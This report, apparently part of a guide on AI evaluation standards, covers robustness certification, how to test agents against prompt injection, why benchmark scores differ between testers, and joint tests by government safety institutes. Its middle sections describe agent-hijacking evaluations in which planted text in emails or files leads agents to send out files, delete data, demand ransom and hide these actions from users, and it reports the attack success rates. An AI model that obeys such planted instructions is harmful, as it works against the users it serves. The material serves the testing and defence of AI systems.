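The tester can only estimate p by sampling, so the mathematical guarantee comes with a confidence level. If the network answers "stop sign" on each of 300 noisy copies, the tester can be 95% confident that p is at least 0.99, provided that the tester chose "stop sign" as the expected answer before drawing the copies.

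A radius of 1.16 is small. Cohen and colleagues point out that a change of size 1.0 could alter one pixel by its full range of 255 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. A sticker that altered 1,000 pixel values by 100 levels each would have a size of about 12.4, more than ten times the certified radius. The guarantee also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their best classifier for radius 1.0 was right on 57% of the unaltered pictures, and both right and certified at that radius on 37%. At radius 3.0 the certified share fell to 12%. A standard could require "certified accuracy of at least 35% at radius 1.0 on this test set". Any laboratory could check this, but it would not protect a car from stickers.

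### Why text has no comparable distance

For photographs, a small distance usually means that a person would see the same thing, so the correct answer should stay the same. For text, the number of changed letters or words doesn't reliably show whether the meaning has changed. Deleting "not" from "do not pay this invoice" reverses the instruction, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. A radius of one word would therefore include some changes that the system should react to and exclude some that it should ignore.

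Attackers don't always need to keep their changes small. Someone who tampers with a road sign wants it to look normal to drivers, but someone who emails an AI assistant can write the whole message, so there is no original text to measure the change against.

The number of possible English sentences is infinite, so a standards body could limit the domain to messages of a certain length, as ISO suggests for language tasks. That would make the set finite but wouldn't provide a way to measure how far apart two messages are. Today's language models are also difficult to analyse. They are transformers, networks that weigh each part of a text against the others, and ISO describes the layers that do this as the hardest part to verify. A developer might still prove that swapping words for listed synonyms never changes an answer, but an attacker would use words that are not on the list.

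### Failure rates from a sample

Without a proof, a tester can try many inputs and count the failures. One test in the draft of Part 3 swaps neighbouring letters at random and checks whether the system's answer changes. If a system's true failure rate is q, its chance of passing all 300 of 300 independent trials is (1 − q)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when q is about 1%. A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

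The draft has a weaker rule for this kind of test. In the version that ISO circulated, a system counts as robust if its measured failure rate is below the threshold, with no allowance for sampling error. With a threshold of 1% and 100 trials, a system whose true failure rate is 1.5% would have no failures, and so pass, about 22% of the time. A better rule would require the upper confidence limit of the failure rate to be below the threshold.

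The limit of 1% applies only to inputs like those in the sample. If all 300 photographs show light rain in one town, the result is poor evidence about performance in a storm on a motorway. If they are consecutive frames from one video, they are hardly independent, and the tester has learned much less than 300 independent photographs would have shown. The limit also doesn't hold against an attacker, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random.

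The draft contains little about attackers. Its clause on measuring adversarial robustness has only two sentences, which propose counting wrong classifications when an attack can change the input by up to a fixed maximum. This works for pictures, but it can't be applied to an email without a way to measure how far the altered text is from the original.

### The attacker's budget

A robustness requirement for text can limit what the attacker may do instead of how far the text may change. It might limit which messages the attacker can write, what they know about the system, and how many attempts, hours or computers they can use. These limits, the attacker's budget, can greatly change the result.

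Suppose each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for 10 attempts, 72% for 25 and over 99% for 100. Two testers could therefore report attack success rates of 5% and 72% for the same system, with neither making an error, if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed 25.

Real attempts are not independent. Suppose an attack always works in five of 100 tasks and never works in the other 95. The success rate for a single attempt is again 5%, but it stays at 5% after 25 attempts, because repeating the attack doesn't help in the other 95 tasks. Skilled attackers raise the rate because they learn from failed attempts and adapt, so their twenty-fifth attempt may be much better than their first. A tester therefore has to measure the success rate at the stated budget and can't calculate it from single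 attempts.

### The January 2025 agent-hijacking evaluation

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's AI centre (now CAISI, then the US AI Safety Institute), shows how much the budget and the choice of attack matter. Agent hijacking means putting malicious instructions into something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent does what the attacker wants.

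The centre used AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich with four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and banking. In each scenario, the agent has an ordinary task from its user and encounters text designed to make it do something harmful. The agent counts as hijacked if it completes the harmful task. The centre tested the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's existing attacks.

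Testers from the centre and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this particular model. They built the attacks on a random sample of the office tasks and measured success on office tasks they had held back, so that an attack could not score well merely by fitting the tasks it was built on. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings. The model was the same in both tests, so the 11% mostly reflected how outdated the old attacks were.

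Repetition had a smaller but still large effect. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25 attempts at each task. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would have brought the rate to almost 100%. The lower rate suggests that the agent resisted some of the tasks quite consistently.

The average also hid differences in the harm done. One of the five tasks was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to steal and delete the user's largest files and then demand a ransom. CAISI noted that a low success rate for stealing data doesn't make that risk negligible. If a requirement set a threshold only for the average, a developer could make up for a dangerous weakness by preventing harmless emails. Setting a separate limit for each harm avoids this.

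### Larger tests in 2026

The evaluation covered one model, which is now two years old. CAISI has since worked on a much larger evaluation with the UK institute, several AI developers and Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI systems. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 succeeded, including some against every model.

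The contest defined the attacker fairly clearly. Participants controlled one fixed part of one outside source, such as an email or a file. They could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, but they could not exchange several messages with the agent. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also hid what it had done from its user. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but this condition reduced the rate of successful attacks to 8.5%.

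The results for two of the models show why a requirement has to say what it is counting:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Share of scenarios with at least one success | 35% | 100% |
| Share of 2,679 selected attacks that succeeded in a rerun | 2.5% | 45% |

Claude did better on every measure, but it would pass a 5% threshold on the first and third and fail on the second. The first row averages many people's attempts, good and bad, while most attackers care more about whether they eventually succeed. The third row uses only attacks that had already worked on at least one model, so they are stronger to begin with.

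Dziemian and colleagues seem to go too far in calling their rates an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. They reason that real attackers usually know less than the participants did, but the participants had three weeks and a prize pool of $40,000, and a better-funded group might find attacks that they missed. Successes in the contest also rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

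NIST's centre, now called CAISSI, is still involved in this work. In January 2026, as CAISI, it asked for comments in the Federal Register (2026) on how to measure and improve the security of agents. The contest has become a series, with rounds in late 2025 and in the first quarter, April, June, July and August of 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model. The report lists CAISSI among the partners.

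### Fixed suites and adaptive tests

A fixed suite of attacks is easy to put in a standard because every laboratory can run the same ones, but it goes out of date and rewards developers for blocking those particular attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

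A suite's usefulness depends on which models its attacks first beat, as well as on its age. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the selected attacks, none of those that had beaten the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 that had beaten Claude worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. A strong model could therefore get a perfect score on a suite collected from weak models without being tested much.

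Adaptive tests, in which testers design attacks for the specific system, deal with both problems but are harder to reproduce. In the contest, one family of very similar attacks, all from a single participant, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A laboratory without that person might have reported that the models were noticeably safer. Two teams with the same budget can get different results because one is more inventive, and a standard can't specify inventiveness.

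A requirement can use both a dated test suite and an adaptive test. The suite, which its publisher replaces every few months, lets laboratories compare results. When a new edition comes out, laboratories should run the old and new editions on the same model to tell whether a lower score comes from a weaker model or a harder suite. The adaptive test, run with a stated budget, then checks whether the system resists more than the published attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that contests can likewise find weaknesses in models that already withstand known attacks.

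Nasr and colleagues object to artificial limits on the attacker's budget because they want to know whether a defence works, not how long it takes to break. They would not call a defence secure if a day on a cluster of computers could defeat it. This is a good reason to make budgets generous and to treat a successful attack as important even if it exceeded the budget. But every test has to stop, and if the requirement doesn't set a limit, each laboratory will choose its own. The budget also needs a date, because attackers will achieve more in the same 40 hours as their tools improve.

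### A model clause

The clause below is for an imaginary assistant that reads and sends email. It describes the attacker by goal, capabilities and knowledge, which are three of the headings in NIST's draft taxonomy of November 2026. The numbers are examples, and a buyer facing greater harm would need stricter ones.

The last test allows eight successes in 300 scenarios, a measured rate of 2.7%, to show that the true rate is below 5%. If the true rate were exactly 5%, eight or fewer successes would occur only about 3% of the time. The confidence level applies only to the attack method the testers chose, not to methods they didn't find.

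1. System: This clause covers version 4.2 of the assistant, including its model, standing instructions, filters and email tools. It does not cover the mail server. After a change to any covered part, the developer must have the assistant tested again.

2. Accidental changes: The tester draws 300 messages at random from those in the October 2026 reference set that the assistant handles correctly. A named program then misspells one word in twenty. The assistant passes if it handles all 300 altered messages correctly, which shows with 95% confidence that it fails on less than about 1% of such messages.

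3. Known attacks: The tester runs the October 2026 attack suite and makes 25 attempts in each scenario. The assistant passes if at least one attempt succeeds in no more than 2% of the scenarios.

4. New attacks: The attacker's goal is to make the assistant send a user's files to a stranger. The attacker can write one incoming message and knows the standing instructions and tools, but has no access to the model's parameters. Three testers have 40 hours each, and 5,000 attempts between them, to develop attacks on practice scenarios. They choose one method and make up to 25 attempts with it in each of 300 further scenarios, which an independent person draws at random from the same pool and keeps from both the testers and the developer until then. The assistant passes if the attack succeeds at least once in no more than eight scenarios, which shows with 95% confidence that this method works in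 fewer than 5% of such scenarios.

5. Expiry: A pass lapses after six months, or earlier if the publisher of the attack suite issues a new edition.

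## Why do two testers get different scores for the same model?

Two testers usually get different scores because they followed different protocols under the same benchmark name. They may have used different questions, worded the prompt differently, allowed answers of different lengths or marked them by different rules. They may also have accessed the model through different companies' servers. Even when all these choices match, rounding in the computer's arithmetic can change an answer. The gaps range from a fraction of a percentage point to more than 20 points.

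### Which questions the model gets

The same instructions can produce different test questions. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public test suite from Stanford University, and compared each answer's score with the official record. On one benchmark, which asks whether two product listings describe the same item, they could not compare any answers because the two runs had drawn different examples. Both runs followed the same instructions for choosing examples, but a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows, so they selected different ones.

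Testers may also run only some of a benchmark's questions. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of trouble with the test infrastructure. If a model solves 70% of 477 problems, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solves.

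Benchmark names often don't show which questions a tester used. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH". The testing firm Artificial Analysis got this score on MATH-500, a smaller selection of problems.

### The MMLU case

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA model scored much lower there than in Meta's own paper on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the company ran the same models through three programs: the benchmark creators' original code, HELM, and the leaderboard's harness, maintained by the non-profit EleutherAI.

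| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The choice of program changed the ranking as well as the scores. LLaMA 65B scored almost eight points higher than Falcon 40B with the original code but four points lower with EleutherAI's harness.

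The original code, HELM and EleutherAI's harness all put five solved examples before each question, and their prompts differed only slightly. EleutherAI's harness left out the line that names the subject and added the word "Choices". The programs differed much more in how they scored the answers. The original code compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest, even if some other word was more probable than all four. HELM had the model generate text and counted only the right letter as correct. EleutherAI's harness calculated the probability of each complete answer, meaning the letter together with the text after it.

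The probability a model assigns to a complete answer depends on the answer's length and wording as well as on whether it is right. If the correct answer is A, a model may assign the highest probability to the letter A but also to the full text of option C. It then gets the mark under the first method and loses it under the third. Hugging Face did not vary the prompt and the scoring separately, so its figures don't show how much each contributed to the 15-point gap.

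EleutherAI's harness was soon updated to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model on the leaderboard. In 2024 Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) started a separate MMLU leaderboard with simple, standardised prompts. CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) explains that the center also published every raw prompt and prediction, so an outsider who gets a different score can look for the first question on which the two runs differ.

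### Prompts and sampling settings

Testers still use different prompts, but on simple benchmarks this now seems to matter less. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI compared four popular programs that run it and found that each used a different prompt and that their default temperatures were 0, 0.5 or 1. It then tried various prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs with the same set-up varied about as much.

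Anthropic reported a score of 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs of the same benchmark, with an uncertainty of three points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to settings but could not tell which ones differed, because testers often don't publish their prompt and temperature.

Testers can't always see the whole prompt. The template that turns a question into input for Llama 3.2, a later Meta model, inserts the current date. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that when a series of runs went past midnight, the change of date alone could make the output differ on up to 37.6% of prompts. They were originally looking for differences between chips, and could easily have mistaken the date's effect for one.

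At temperatures above zero, the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its probabilities, so its score varies from run to run. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 30 problems. The standard deviation of its score is about nine percentage points for a single run and about two for an average of 16 runs. Two testers who each run the test once could easily get scores ten points apart using the same setup.

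When a model is tested as an agent, its score also depends on the scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a 2026 paper, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro with one scaffold and 55.4% with another.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token and so should give the same answer every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports that the company gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New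 York City".

The variation arises in five steps:

1. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010.
2. A model's probabilities come from a huge number of long sums. The software splits each sum into parts that a graphics chip (GPU) can work on at the same time, and it chooses the split that is fastest for the amount of work at hand.
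3. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, so the order of additions for one user's request can depend on how many other people are using the model.
4. A different order changes the probabilities very slightly, which matters only when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another.
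5. The model builds each new token on the ones before it, so a single different token can send the rest of the answer in another direction.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that a model's answers vary because the order of additions in its calculations depends on the size of the batch. It rejects the common explanation that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, since the same matrix multiplication gave exactly the same result every time when it ran on its own. After the company rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new version was slower, and in a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

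This remedy doesn't cover differences between types of chip. Cooper and colleagues ran three small models at temperature zero on three types of Nvidia GPU with identical software. Depending on the model and benchmark, the text differed between at least two of the GPU types on 31% to 100% of the problems. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones reduced this to at most about 0.5%. Also fixing the order of additions in most of the calculation removed the differences in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and left only one problem with differing text in the twelfth. Cooper and colleagues estimate that, without fixing the order of additions, ten times the precision gives about a tenth as many changed tokens, and that no level of precision eliminates them.

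Two different texts can still contain the same final answer, so scores vary less than the texts do. Yuan and colleagues tested four models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Scores varied most for a small DeepSeek model that reasons at length before it answers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. AIME 2024 has only 30 mathematics problems, so each is worth more than three points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. When the model ran with 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero on AIME and 0.12 points on the larger set.

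### Reasoning effort and token limits

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can often set the reasoning effort and the token limit. A model that reaches the limit before giving a final answer normally gets no mark, even if its reasoning was on the right track. According to Epoch AI, the larger version of gpt-oss needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA Diamond, and some companies that offer the model allow fewer.

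A limit on answer length can also magnify the effect of rounding differences. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the length of the small DeepSeek model's answers to the same AIME problem varied across set-ups, with an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. An answer might therefore fit within the limit on one machine and get cut off on another.

Some settings never reach the model. Epoch AI sent requests for gpt-oss to Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. The effort setting did not reach the model, so it performed the same at low, medium and high. A tester who tried only the high setting would have published a "high effort" score without knowing the setting had no effect.

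### Providers, quantisation and silent updates

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, other companies, called providers, can run the model on their own servers and sell access to it. Epoch AI ran several such models on GPQA Diamond, changing only the provider and averaging four runs each time. Scores differed between providers for every model, and Epoch AI considers the provider the biggest source of variation for models of this kind. Some providers returned empty or shortened answers, some had lower token limits than they advertised, and some rejected requests when too many arrived.

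These gaps are partly due to unreliable service. Epoch AI retried a failed request up to three times and then marked it as wrong, though for the scores on its public website it normally makes sure that no failed requests remain. A less careful tester might not notice the failures. Batzner and colleagues found a similar problem in HELM's official records, where one model scored zero on a reasoning benchmark because all its recorded answers were empty. When they ran the model themselves, it produced answers and earned a few marks.

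Providers also had more trouble with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with the established Qwen3. These problems tend to disappear in the months after a release, so a tester who publishes in the first week may report a lower score than one who waits.

The interface a tester uses to reach a model can affect the score as much as the provider does. Many companies offer a standard interface modeled on OpenAI's, so that one test program can work with all of them, but it may not support all of a model's features. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one. OpenAI reported that using its newer interface raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%.

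Quantisation means storing a model's parameters with fewer digits to save memory and money. This changes the parameters, so the tester is measuring a slightly different model, often without being told. Outsiders can sometimes detect quantisation, but only if they have a correct copy of the model on their own machines and details of the provider's software. Epoch AI's comparison does not separate the effect of quantisation from the effects of other differences between providers.

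Perplexity, the usual measure of the damage from quantisation, is ambiguous because it can be calculated per token or per word. It shows how well a model predicts a text, with lower values being better. For one Llama 2 model, Batzner and colleagues calculated a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word from the same predictions. A reader who compared the per-token figure for the original model with the per-word figure for a quantised one would wrongly conclude that quantisation had done great harm.

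Developers also change models without changing their names. OpenAI offers dated versions and promises not to alter them in ways that affect the output, but a general name such as "gpt-3.5-turbo" can refer to different versions at different times. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody has yet shown how well OpenAI keeps this promise. They reran a study that had given only the general name. The study's method for summarising program code now did worse than the simple baseline for Python and PHP, and they suspect a newer version of the model caused this.

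### Refusals

In tests of dangerous abilities, scores can also differ because the model or a filter around it may refuse to answer. Suppose a model gets 100 questions on virology, refuses ten and answers 72 of the others correctly. The score is 72% if the tester marks refusals as wrong and 80% if the tester leaves them out. If the developer gives a third tester a version that refuses nothing, that tester might get anything from 72% to 82%, depending on how many of the ten refused questions the model can answer. The first score describes what an ordinary user can get from the system, while the third is closer to the model's underlying ability.

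### Graders

A marking program that looks only for the letter B will miss a correct answer written in words, so testers often use a second language model as the grader. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) cites earlier findings that the marks these graders give vary with an answer's fluency, length and formatting, and with the wording of the marking instructions. Two testers with different graders, or with the same grader and different instructions, can therefore give different marks to the same answers. In tests such as tau-bench, another model plays the customer, and its behaviour affects the answers themselves.

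Human graders disagree too. In the ReproNLP project, laboratories repeat published evaluations in which people judged the output of language software. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight reruns of six such evaluations. In one, two people checked whether definitions of scientific terms contained errors. The original study showed a clear ranking of three systems, with errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of their definitions, but the rerun found similar rates for all three, at 57%, 51% and 54%.

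These figures count a definition as wrong only if both people found an error. If an error found by either person is enough, the first system's error rate in the original study rises from 16% to 38%, so the rule for combining their judgements made a large difference.

Other reruns came closer to the original results. In one evaluation, people chose the best and worst of four summaries each time, and the rerun gave almost exactly the same results. In another, people rated the readability of questions and answers about children's stories on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings in the rerun were 0.6 to 0.9 points lower, but the three sources of questions kept their order. The ranking of systems can therefore stay the same even when their scores change, but it doesn't always. When two laboratories repeated a comparison of two summarising systems, one confirmed the original order and the other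 reversed it.

### Leaked questions and internet access

A model that has trained on a benchmark's questions can score far higher on them than on new ones. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports that small models from the older BART family, deliberately trained on public test items, scored about 96 out of 100 on NarrativeQA, a test of reading comprehension. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model on HELM's leaderboard, had scored 80. This is an extreme case, since developers who accidentally include test questions in their training data don't usually train on them so intensively.

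Hugging Face later replaced the benchmarks on its leaderboard, including MMLU. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that the old ones had become too easy and that some newer models showed signs of having trained on the questions or on very similar data.

A model with internet access can also find the questions online during the test. Testers try to prevent this by blocking websites that carry the benchmark, but new copies keep appearing, so they have to keep updating the list of blocked sites. Two testers who use different lists, or the same list a few months apart, may leave different copies of the benchmark accessible to the model.

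### How far apart published scores are

IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* (2026) reports that scores for nominally identical evaluations can differ by up to 20 percentage points. The article cites no source for this number. Its only example is the MMLU case, a 15-point gap that also appears in Batzner and colleagues' paper on the same project. The number is plausible, given MiniMax's 23-point gap, but it describes the extreme, so a tester should normally expect a smaller difference.

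Reuel and colleagues give a better idea of how common disagreement is. They collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Where more than one organisation had reported a score, the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. But only one organisation had reported a score for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing from 96.5% of the entries.

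The evidence from GPQA is more reassuring. Epoch AI ran the test on each developer's best model, and most of its scores closely matched the developers' own. GPQA has fixed questions with one right letter each, so it is easy to run and leaves less room for differences than most of the benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues covered.

The size of the gap seems to depend heavily on the benchmark. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared scores from its own test program with HELM's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical difference was 0.07 across six benchmarks and 0.25 across four others, which the paper excluded because the two programs ranked the models in different orders.

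### Attempts to rerun published studies

To find out why two scores differ, a tester has to be able to run the original test, and often can't. Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 papers that reported experiments with language models at two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. Of the 69 that used OpenAI's models, 18 came with code and data that looked complete, but the experiments could be run for only five of those 18.

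The researchers repeated each of the five studies up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study. They partly reproduced two and could not reproduce the other three. The largest gap was in a study of translating programs from one language to another, which had reported that GPT-4 succeeded in 79.9% of translations from Python. The reruns succeeded in 46% to 55%. The gap could be due to a different version of GPT-4, since the original paper did not say which it used, or to the software that ran the translated programs, which the researchers had to rebuild.

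These papers mostly tested tools built on a model, not the model itself, and a standard benchmark with public code should be easier to rerun. Most of the obstacles were ordinary, such as missing files and unspecified versions of software libraries. The only obstacle specific to commercial models was that five of the 18 studies depended on models OpenAI had since retired, which nobody outside OpenAI could fix.

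### What a specification can do about each cause

A test specification can remove differences that come from testers' own choices by specifying those choices. It can't remove chance, but it can require enough repeated runs to measure how much chance affects the scores. Testers have little control over what happens inside a provider's or developer's systems. Rounding differences can come under either the tester's choices or the provider's systems, because a tester who runs the model on suitable machines can fix the order of additions, while one who uses a provider's servers can only measure the variation.

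| Cause | Size of the effect in the cases above | What a specification can do |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | No questions in common on one HELM benchmark | Remove it |
| Prompt and reading of answers | 15 points for LLaMA on MMLU | Remove it |
| Interface to the model | Up to 23 points on tau-bench | Remove it |
| Reasoning effort and token limit | An answer that gets cut off usually scores zero | Remove it, if the provider applies the settings |
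| Marking of refusals | 8 points in the virology example | Remove it |
| Internet access during the test | Depends on what the model finds | Remove it by working offline |
| Random choice of tokens | Standard deviation of about 9 points for one run of 30 problems | Measure it |
| Rounding at temperature zero | Standard deviation of up to 9 points on 30 problems, about 1 point on 500 | Measure it, or remove it on the tester's own machines |
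| Judgement of graders | Error rate of 16% in one study and 57% in its rerun | Measure it |
| Provider faults and quantisation | Differences for every model that Epoch AI tested | Outside the tester's control |
| Silent updates and retired models | Five of 18 studies relied on retired models | Outside the tester's control |
| Test questions in the training data | 96 against 80 on NarrativeQA, in a deliberate case | Outside the tester's control |

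## What happened when government institutes ran the same tests?

The institutes in the Network held three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. Several institutes tried to run the same test and publish their separate scores on only one benchmark. The scores differed by up to 6.5 percentage points at first, and by 1.6 points after the institutes compared their code. In most of the other tests, a single institute ran the model, while the rest translated questions, marked answers or analysed the results.

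Other sciences measure how much laboratories differ by holding interlaboratory comparisons. An organiser might send samples of the same water to twenty laboratories, which all measure the lead in it by the same written method without seeing each other's results. The Network's exercises are the nearest thing AI has to this, but some parts are much nearer than others:

| Test | Who ran the model | Can readers compare institutes? |
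|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Yes |
| Reading comprehension, 2024 | US, UK and Singapore, with different prompts on purpose | Yes, but not on the same protocol |
| Questions in 14 languages, 2024 | US | No |
| Safeguards in ten languages, February 2025 | Singapore, with Japan and Australia each repeating one language | No |
| Cybersecurity, February 2025 | UK | No |
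| Agents, leaks and fraud, July 2025 | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Only how people marked the English runs |
| Agents, cybersecurity, July 2025 | UK, EU and Australia | No, the results are pooled |

### The 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose parameters Meta has published. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' report on the tests, *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, covers three public benchmarks. The institutes knew that two of these had become too easy for current models, but their aim was to learn how to test together, not to learn more about Llama.

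The closest match was on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems for schoolchildren. All three institutes put eight solved examples before each problem and had the model reason step by step. Singapore scored 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The teams then exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the gaps to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer and in how many tokens the model could use. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

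The remaining 1.6-point gap between the UK and the US amounts to about 21 of GSM8K's 1,319 problems. The two institutes reported uncertainties of 0.6 and 0.5 points, which match the standard error for a sample of that size. This uncertainty comes from the choice of problems, and both institutes used the same ones, so it can't explain the gap. One possible cause is the solved examples. Singapore and the US used the same eight and scored only 0.2 points apart, while the UK seems to have used different ones.

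A gap of 1.6 points is also weaker evidence of agreement when the test is easy. The model got 5.2% of the problems wrong in the British run and 3.6% in the American one, so the UK counted over 40% more errors. On a harder benchmark, where a model solves about half the problems, the same differences in set-up could change the score much more.

Singapore corrected its score after the teams had seen each other's results. Comparing results is a sensible way to find a bug, but it tends to make laboratories look more alike than they are, because people search hardest for errors in the score that stands out and stop when the scores agree. The institutes discussed registering their methods before a test and agreeing on how to report negative results.

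On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The scores below are F1 scores, which give partial credit when an answer shares words with the correct one:

| Institute | Solved examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
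| US | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

The 9.4-point gap between the UK and US scores measures the effect of elicitation, but it is little evidence of how closely two laboratories would agree if they followed the same instructions. It also doesn't show which change helped the model most, since the US had added reasoning, written more detailed instructions and spent extra time improving the prompt. The institutes responded by reporting the range of scores across prompting strategies. This is more informative than choosing one of the three as the true score, because a buyer who plans to use a simple prompt and a government that wants to know what the model can do at its best need different figures.

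Only the US ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, in fourteen languages, so there were no results from a second laboratory to compare. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

### One test in ten languages

In the second exercise, the institutes asked whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English, and whether a language model can replace human graders. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which the report anonymises as Models A and B, with up to 699 prompts per language. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its rules).

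Singapore ran both models in all ten languages and sent the answers to the other institutes, where speakers of each language marked them as acceptable or not. On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Most languages did slightly worse than English, and none fell more than about 10–15% behind. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, English did worse than several other languages.

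Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves, with the same settings but a slightly different computing environment. This part of the exercise could have shown how much laboratories differ, but the main text of the report doesn't compare the two countries' scores with Singapore's or give any figures for repeatability. Singapore ran the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, judged the runs "sufficiently consistent", and used a single run per language for the results.

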